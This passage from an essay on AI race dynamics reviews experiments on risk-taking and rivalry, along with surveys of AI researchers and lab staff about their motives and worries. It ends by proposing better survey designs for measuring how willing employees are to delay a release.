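Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each on average. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Pairs therefore earn far more by both choosing Safe at the two higher risk levels, but slightly less at 10%, so choosing Unsafe in the 10% group was not a failure to cooperate.

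### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%, practically no difference (*p* = 0.84 before any correction for multiple tests).

They also expected players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not significantly predict Unsafe play (*p* = 0.148), and its effect did not depend significantly on the maximum risk (*p* = 0.168).

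Such a large increase in risk made no difference, which is odd because players had passed a test of the rules. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. When earnings strongly affected which strategies spread, Unsafe play collapsed once the maximum risk rose much above 60%. The model fitted the real players best when earnings had little influence on which strategies spread.

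The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, more often than either of the other two groups (*p* = 0.049 for each comparison, after correction). The averages show this clearly, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction. The difference is weak evidence because the groups played at different times and differed in other ways, such as nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and earlier moves.

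### Copying and falling behind

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They used regressions, which estimate how each factor relates to the chance of an Unsafe choice while holding the others constant. A positive coefficient means an Unsafe choice is more likely. The first two columns come from their fullest models, and the third comes from the type of analysis they had registered in advance.

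| Factor | Full model | Full model with first-round choice | Registered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the opponent | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |

The clearest pattern is that players copied each other's Unsafe moves. A coefficient of 0.607 corresponds to a rise in a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%. The registered model gives a much smaller estimate, probably because it allows for some pairs being less cautious than others throughout the game. Two players who both like risk will seem to copy each other even if neither is reacting. Still, people often match each other's moves in other repeated games, so some real copying is plausible.

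The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. The coefficient of −0.296 for being one step ahead would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This result is barely significant, in only one of the two full models, and applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. When both had chosen Unsafe, the same model's estimates imply that being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. In a simpler model that averages over these situations, the coefficient for being ahead is 0.065, which has the opposite sign and is not significant.

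Players who started with Unsafe tended to choose it later, but this association was only marginally significant in the full model. All the factors together explained little of the variation in players' choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and don't establish cause and effect. Because every player had an opponent, the experiment also can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. Another experiment could test the effect of position much better by randomly giving some players a head start.

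### Personal rivals

Players in the race experiment were strangers competing for money. Gavin Kilduff, a management researcher at New York University, studies competitors who have a history with each other. He uses "rivalry" for a relationship that makes winning matter more than the prize alone would justify. Rivalry tends to develop between similar people who compete repeatedly in close contests. Kilduff told strategy+business, in *The Upsides and Dark Sides of Rivalry*, that runners ran about 5 seconds per kilometre faster in races against a rival.

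People also seem to behave worse against rivals. *Whatever it takes* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league. Referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards in matches between teams from the same city and 4.25 in other matches. The difference remained after adjusting for attendance, league position and the referee's usual strictness, although referees may still watch same-city matches more closely.

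Kilduff and colleagues then ran three experiments on dishonesty:

- Students at Ohio State University could lie to a student elsewhere to try to earn 80 cents instead of 40. Half of them lied when the other student was supposedly from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, compared with 12.2% when the student was from one of two other universities. Only 65 students counted in this comparison.
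- Online participants played a car dealer selling used equipment. When the buyer was a long-standing rival, 56.4% misled him about another offer, compared with 32.7% when the buyer was a newer competitor.
- Other participants imagined the same negotiation with someone they knew. They used deception 46.8% of the time against a personal rival, 24.7% against another competitor and 19.3% against an acquaintance.

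The financial incentives did not depend on who the opponent was, so money can't explain these differences. In the last experiment, people who imagined a rival cared more about their status relative to that person, and their self-worth depended more on winning. Both were associated with a stronger focus on the result, which was associated with more deception. This is fairly direct evidence that concern for status can make people behave worse, although the stakes were tiny or imaginary.

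Rivalry may also increase risk-taking. In *Going for It on Fourth Down* (2018), To, Kilduff and colleagues had 137 University of Arizona students play a card game against an opponent wearing the hat of either a rival university or a neutral one. Each card added points, except for two of the 32 that wiped out the round's score, so each extra card turned over was a risk. Over four rounds, students facing the supposed rival turned over an average of 81 cards, compared with 69 for the others, and their heart rates rose more.

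The same paper found smaller effects in professional American football. After a touchdown, a team can take a nearly certain point or try for two points with a success rate of about 46%. Teams tried for two 6.67% of the time against major rivals and 4.86% against other opponents. They also took slightly more risks against rivals on fourth down, when a failed attempt gives the opponent the ball in a better position. These effects appeared only after adjusting for differences between teams and seasons. On fourth down, rivalry made no difference to teams at least 14 points ahead, but this pattern did not appear in two-point attempts.

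In Converse and Reinhard's experiments (*On Rivalry and Goal Pursuit*, 2016), people saw contests with rivals as part of a longer story, which made them care more about how others would remember the result. When the psychologists increased this concern directly, people became more eager and less cautious. Wanting a legacy can make a founder careful, but a rival could make him think less about how people will remember the technology and more about how they will remember the contest.

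*When Rivalry Backfires* (Grad, Riedl and Kilduff, 2026) is the study closest to the work of AI labs. It covers 16,846 software developers in programming contests whose organisers randomly assigned them to groups. On average, developers performed better in groups with more of their rivals, but less skilled developers and those at risk of losing status performed worse. The study didn't measure how carefully developers worked, so it can't show whether the better performers took more risks.

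### What carries over to AI labs

The leaders of AI labs fit Kilduff's description of rivals well. Altman, Musk and Amodei were at OpenAI together and now run competing companies, whose models often overtake one another within months. In NYU Stern's *"Hot Headed" Business Rivalries Impact Strategic Decision-Making* (2020), Kilduff suggests that managers may base decisions on their firm's history with another firm. In the enmity model, a personal quarrel would raise enmity (*e*) without changing how dangerous the rival's AI is.

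Lying for 40 cents is very different from skipping a safety test, however, and a lab's decisions usually involve many people, some of whom have never met the rival. To and colleagues expect rivalry to help organisations that need to experiment and to harm those whose priority is avoiding mistakes. A frontier lab needs to do both, so rivalry could improve its research while weakening its testing.

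Of the behaviors in the race experiment, copying the opponent is the most likely to apply to labs. OpenAI's rules already let it copy a less careful competitor. But copying can also spread caution, since players were less likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had chosen Safe, much as other labs followed Anthropic's lead on safety policy in 2023.

Unlike labs, though, players knew exactly what their opponent had done. Labs see each other's products but rarely each other's testing, so they often have to guess, as biologists do in priority races. A lab that wrongly thinks a rival is cutting corners may cut corners too.

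The idea that falling behind makes people less careful fits some companies' decisions better than it fits the experiment. Google accepted more risk after ChatGPT came out, and Anthropic's promise to delay now applies mainly when it is clearly ahead. But both companies also had revenue to protect, so these cases don't show that being behind has an effect of its own.

The players were not AI developers, and they made their decisions within minutes. More importantly for the study of non-monetary motives, they were anonymous and played for a £2 prize, so nobody could win fame, carry out a mission or embarrass a former colleague. The experiment shows how people respond to a financial race but provides little evidence about status, legacy or loyalty. Kilduff's studies are more useful for those motives.

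The risk also fell only on the player who took it. The loser of a race kept everything he had earned, whereas an AI disaster could harm the public and the losing labs too. The experiment therefore can't show whether developers would be more or less careful than the players. They might be more careful because many people who would gamble with their own money would refuse to gamble with strangers' lives, or less careful because a company doesn't pay for most of the harm it could cause.

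To and colleagues suggest that rivalry may have less effect on people who decide before they are caught up in the contest. A lab could do this by setting its tests and release conditions before it knows when a competitor will launch. Anthropic's promise to pause was a commitment of this kind, but the company later rewrote it.

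## What surveys of AI researchers and lab staff show

Experiments with students and paid strangers don't establish what AI developers want. Surveys of developers could show this, but most cover what AI will do or how dangerous it is, and few cover why developers build it. Most respondents are academics, who have no say in when a frontier lab releases a model.

### Asking about motives

In *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) asked people who research AI for games about their motives. He emailed first authors from two 2021 conferences and received 27 responses. Before showing them a list of possible motives, he asked them to explain in their own words why they had written a recent paper, so that the list would not influence their answers. About half mentioned personal interest. Others wanted industry to use their work or wanted to do something new.

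Respondents rated the importance of various motives from 1 to 5. Personal interest had the highest average, 4.7, and commercialisation the lowest, 1.93. Among respondents under 30, commercialisation averaged 1.5.

Cook warns readers to treat these numbers as anecdotal. Earlier research also found that many scientists don't like to admit they work for money. People who study AI for games have few chances to sell their work, so their lack of interest in money is weak evidence about the motives of researchers who own shares in OpenAI.

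His reading of the published papers is more useful. None of the AI papers at one of the conferences mentioned personal interest in the subject as a motive, although researchers in the field rated it highest. The papers cited lower costs, business uses and new capabilities instead. Researchers can therefore leave their most common motive out of their official reasons without lying, and the same may be true of AI labs when they explain why they are building a model.

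### What worries researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, which comes from University College London. In June and July 2024, the team invited nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint archive. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations.

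Of these respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Only 9% thought the risks were greater. The 87% includes people who thought the risks were as large as the benefits, so the share who saw a net benefit is smaller.

The survey also included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the 3,718 people who answered named existential risk, such as human extinction. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). About 3% were most worried that companies develop AI for profit, and 0.2% named international competition or conflict.

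Almost a quarter of the answers concerned what other people might do with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as some evidence of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for its uses. Many physicists at Los Alamos took a similar view. But two thirds of the AI researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for the systems' real-world effects. Agreeing with this in a survey doesn't commit them to anything, so it may not affect what they build.

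Just over half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to worry most about extinction or loss of control (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed). The belief that someone will build AGI anyway is the first premise of the less-careful-rival argument. The survey can't show whether this belief causes either attitude. People excited about AGI may find it easier to believe that it is coming.

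Researchers in companies answered much like those in universities. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of each group named existential risk. Company researchers worried more about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The company group includes researchers at any firm, so the comparison doesn't isolate frontier labs.

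### The apparent conflict over extinction

AI Impacts, a research organisation that focuses on existential risk, seems to have found much more alarm. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major conferences or in journals, and asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

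Both results can be true of the same people. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity may still worry most about misinformation, because she sees it every day. A survey of 100 researchers would roughly match both findings if 40 of them gave extinction a 10% chance and only three of those 40 named it as their main worry.

The two questions also measure different things. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. Asking them for the probability of extinction makes them think about it even if they never had before, and they give a precise number whether or not they have a considered opinion.

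The way the London team sorted the answers widened the gap. The AI Impacts question groups permanent disempowerment with extinction, but O'Donovan and colleagues put "eventual disempowerment of humans" (1.0%) in a separate category from existential risk (3.4%). They also had separate categories for worries about control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified safety problems (1.6%). Together, these five categories add up to 12%. The share of respondents thinking of a catastrophe is somewhat lower, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories and some answers were about lesser problems, but it is probably well above 3%.

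O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. That conclusion is stronger than their survey question supports, since people can take a danger seriously without ranking it first, and half of the same respondents thought AGI inevitable. In another survey they describe, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

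Neither kind of question measures how much caution researchers want. A survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came closer by asking about priorities, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to choose that answer. Most lab leaders would probably choose it too, and say that their own company pursues both goals.

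### Support for safety research in 2019

Many researchers already wanted more work on AI safety before chatbots made the subject famous. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 68% wanted the field to give AI safety, broadly defined, a higher priority, and 59% supported reviewing research before publication if it might do harm, even though scientists earn credit by publishing.

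They also asked respondents what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public. This is the nearest any of these surveys comes to a choice involving personal sacrifice, although threatening to resign is much less risky than resigning, and a hypothetical threat is less risky still. If Anthropic's staff felt the same way in 2026, their views gave Dario Amodei another reason to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

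Fear of China was weak among these researchers. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated the importance of managing the risks of US-China competition at 1.8, well below every other issue on a list of 13. The American public rated it at 2.5. Zhang and colleagues caution that some researchers may have considered the danger real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. But hardly anyone named geopolitics in the 2024 survey, and few of the lab employees who commented on "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 described China as a threat. The fear seems to be more common among the politicians and executives who cite it than among researchers.

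### Anthropic's poll of its staff

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. The two groups agreed fairly closely about what AI could already do but not about its future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

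If anything, the method exaggerates how much the public agrees with the staff. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that US adults could answer "don't know" and that the analysis left those answers out. Between 12% and 21% chose this option, depending on the question, so probably between 31% and 34% of all US adults expected a Nobel-level discovery. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

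These answers are forecasts, but they suggest why several motives might be stronger inside a lab than outside it. An employee who expects AI to make great discoveries by 2030 has only a few years to influence how it turns out, help build it, or build it before a rival does.

Motive could also have shaped the forecasts, since fast progress would make the employees' shares more valuable. Sacher and colleagues instead emphasise experience with AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Anthropic also attracts people who already expect rapid progress, so its staff probably differed from the public before they joined. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, which is evidence against simple wishful thinking.

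The questions covered capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and finding new work, so the answers can't show how many Anthropic employees share the fears that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks expressed after Jacob Coxon resigned.

### Who answers

Most people who receive a survey ignore it, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

| Survey | Invited | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
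| Cook | 114 | 27 | 24% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,030 | 524 | 17% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Sacher and colleagues (staff only) | about 5,600 | 1,334 | about 24% |

The 5,600 figure for Anthropic counts people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn that summer, so the share is a rough estimate. The London team reports a 7.6% response rate, but this includes everyone who started the survey.

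A large sample does not correct for bias in who chooses to respond. With 3,718 answers, chance alone would move the 3.4% figure for existential risk by only about 0.6 points in either direction. But if 10% of all researchers worried most about extinction and were a third as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only 3.6% of respondents. The bias could equally have inflated the figure, since nobody knows which group was more likely to respond.

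A survey's sponsor can also affect its results. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer a survey from an organisation that studies it than those who find the subject silly. Anthropic's employees knew their answers were going to their employer, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. A workforce that expects spectacular progress is good publicity for such a company. Anthropic says the answers are not its own plans or forecasts, but an investor could easily read them that way.

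### Fear of identification

Employees who criticise their lab have more to lose than academics who criticise the field. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire about how staff use AI, begins by asking for the respondent's name, and also asks for their team, number of direct reports and start date. These questions are reasonable for a study of work habits, but few people would report on such a form that their manager had cut a safety test short. Removing the name would not help much, because the other three answers are often enough to identify someone.

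AIWI, the whistleblower support group, is trying to avoid this problem in a survey it designed with Coventry University. The survey is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle complaints. Every question is optional, including the one about where respondents work. AIWI has promised a report but had apparently not published any results by early December 2026.

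Anonymity makes it harder to confirm that respondents work at a lab. AIWI plans to include trivial questions that only insiders could answer and to look for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. It promises "no metadata collection" on its page but also says there that it monitors metadata on survey completion, and this inconsistency might deter the most nervous employees. People with a grievance are also likely to be overrepresented, since they have the most reason to spend 15 minutes on the survey.

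*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* reports that anonymous surveys have found AI employees afraid of retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries and recommends letting people report anonymously.

Survey researchers have a partial remedy that doesn't require staff to trust the sponsor. Each employee privately flips a coin before answering a question such as "Have you kept quiet about a safety concern?" Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a yes doesn't show that any particular person kept quiet. If 60% of staff say yes, about 50 of those percentage points come from people who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, which means about 20% of that half, and so about 20% of all staff, have kept quiet.

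### Questions that would reveal motives

A better survey would ask about trade-offs instead of asking people to rate their own motives. Suppose that a lab's next model produces a worrying test result that would take time to investigate. Employees could say how long they would hold the model back, with each of them randomly assigned one of these conditions:

- No rival will delay.
- Every rival will delay for just as long.
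- No rival will delay, but the employee's shares will keep their value.
- No rival will delay, but the one that would launch first is more careful than the employee's own lab.

If people accept a much longer delay in the second condition than in the first, competition is making them less cautious. The third condition shows how much of this effect is due to money. The fourth tests the less-careful-rival argument, because people who worry only about a careless rival winning should be willing to delay when the rival is careful. Respondents who aren't willing probably want their own lab to be first. Since each person sees only one condition, nobody would have to admit to greed or vanity. With as many respondents as Anthropic had, each condition would get about 330 answers, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points.

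The survey could also estimate the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. Employees would assume that a rival's AI is 90% likely to be safe and say how likely their own lab's AI would have to be safe for them to prefer that their lab win. Enmity is 1 − *s*/*r*, where *s* is the answer and *r* is the rival's safety, so someone who answers 72% has an enmity of 0.2.

The survey should also ask employees to predict their colleagues' answers. If most would accept a three-month delay but think few others would, a lab could become more cautious just by publishing the result. Because people often misjudge what they would do, the survey should ask about the last time they thought a safety test was too short, including whether they told anyone and whether the test got longer.
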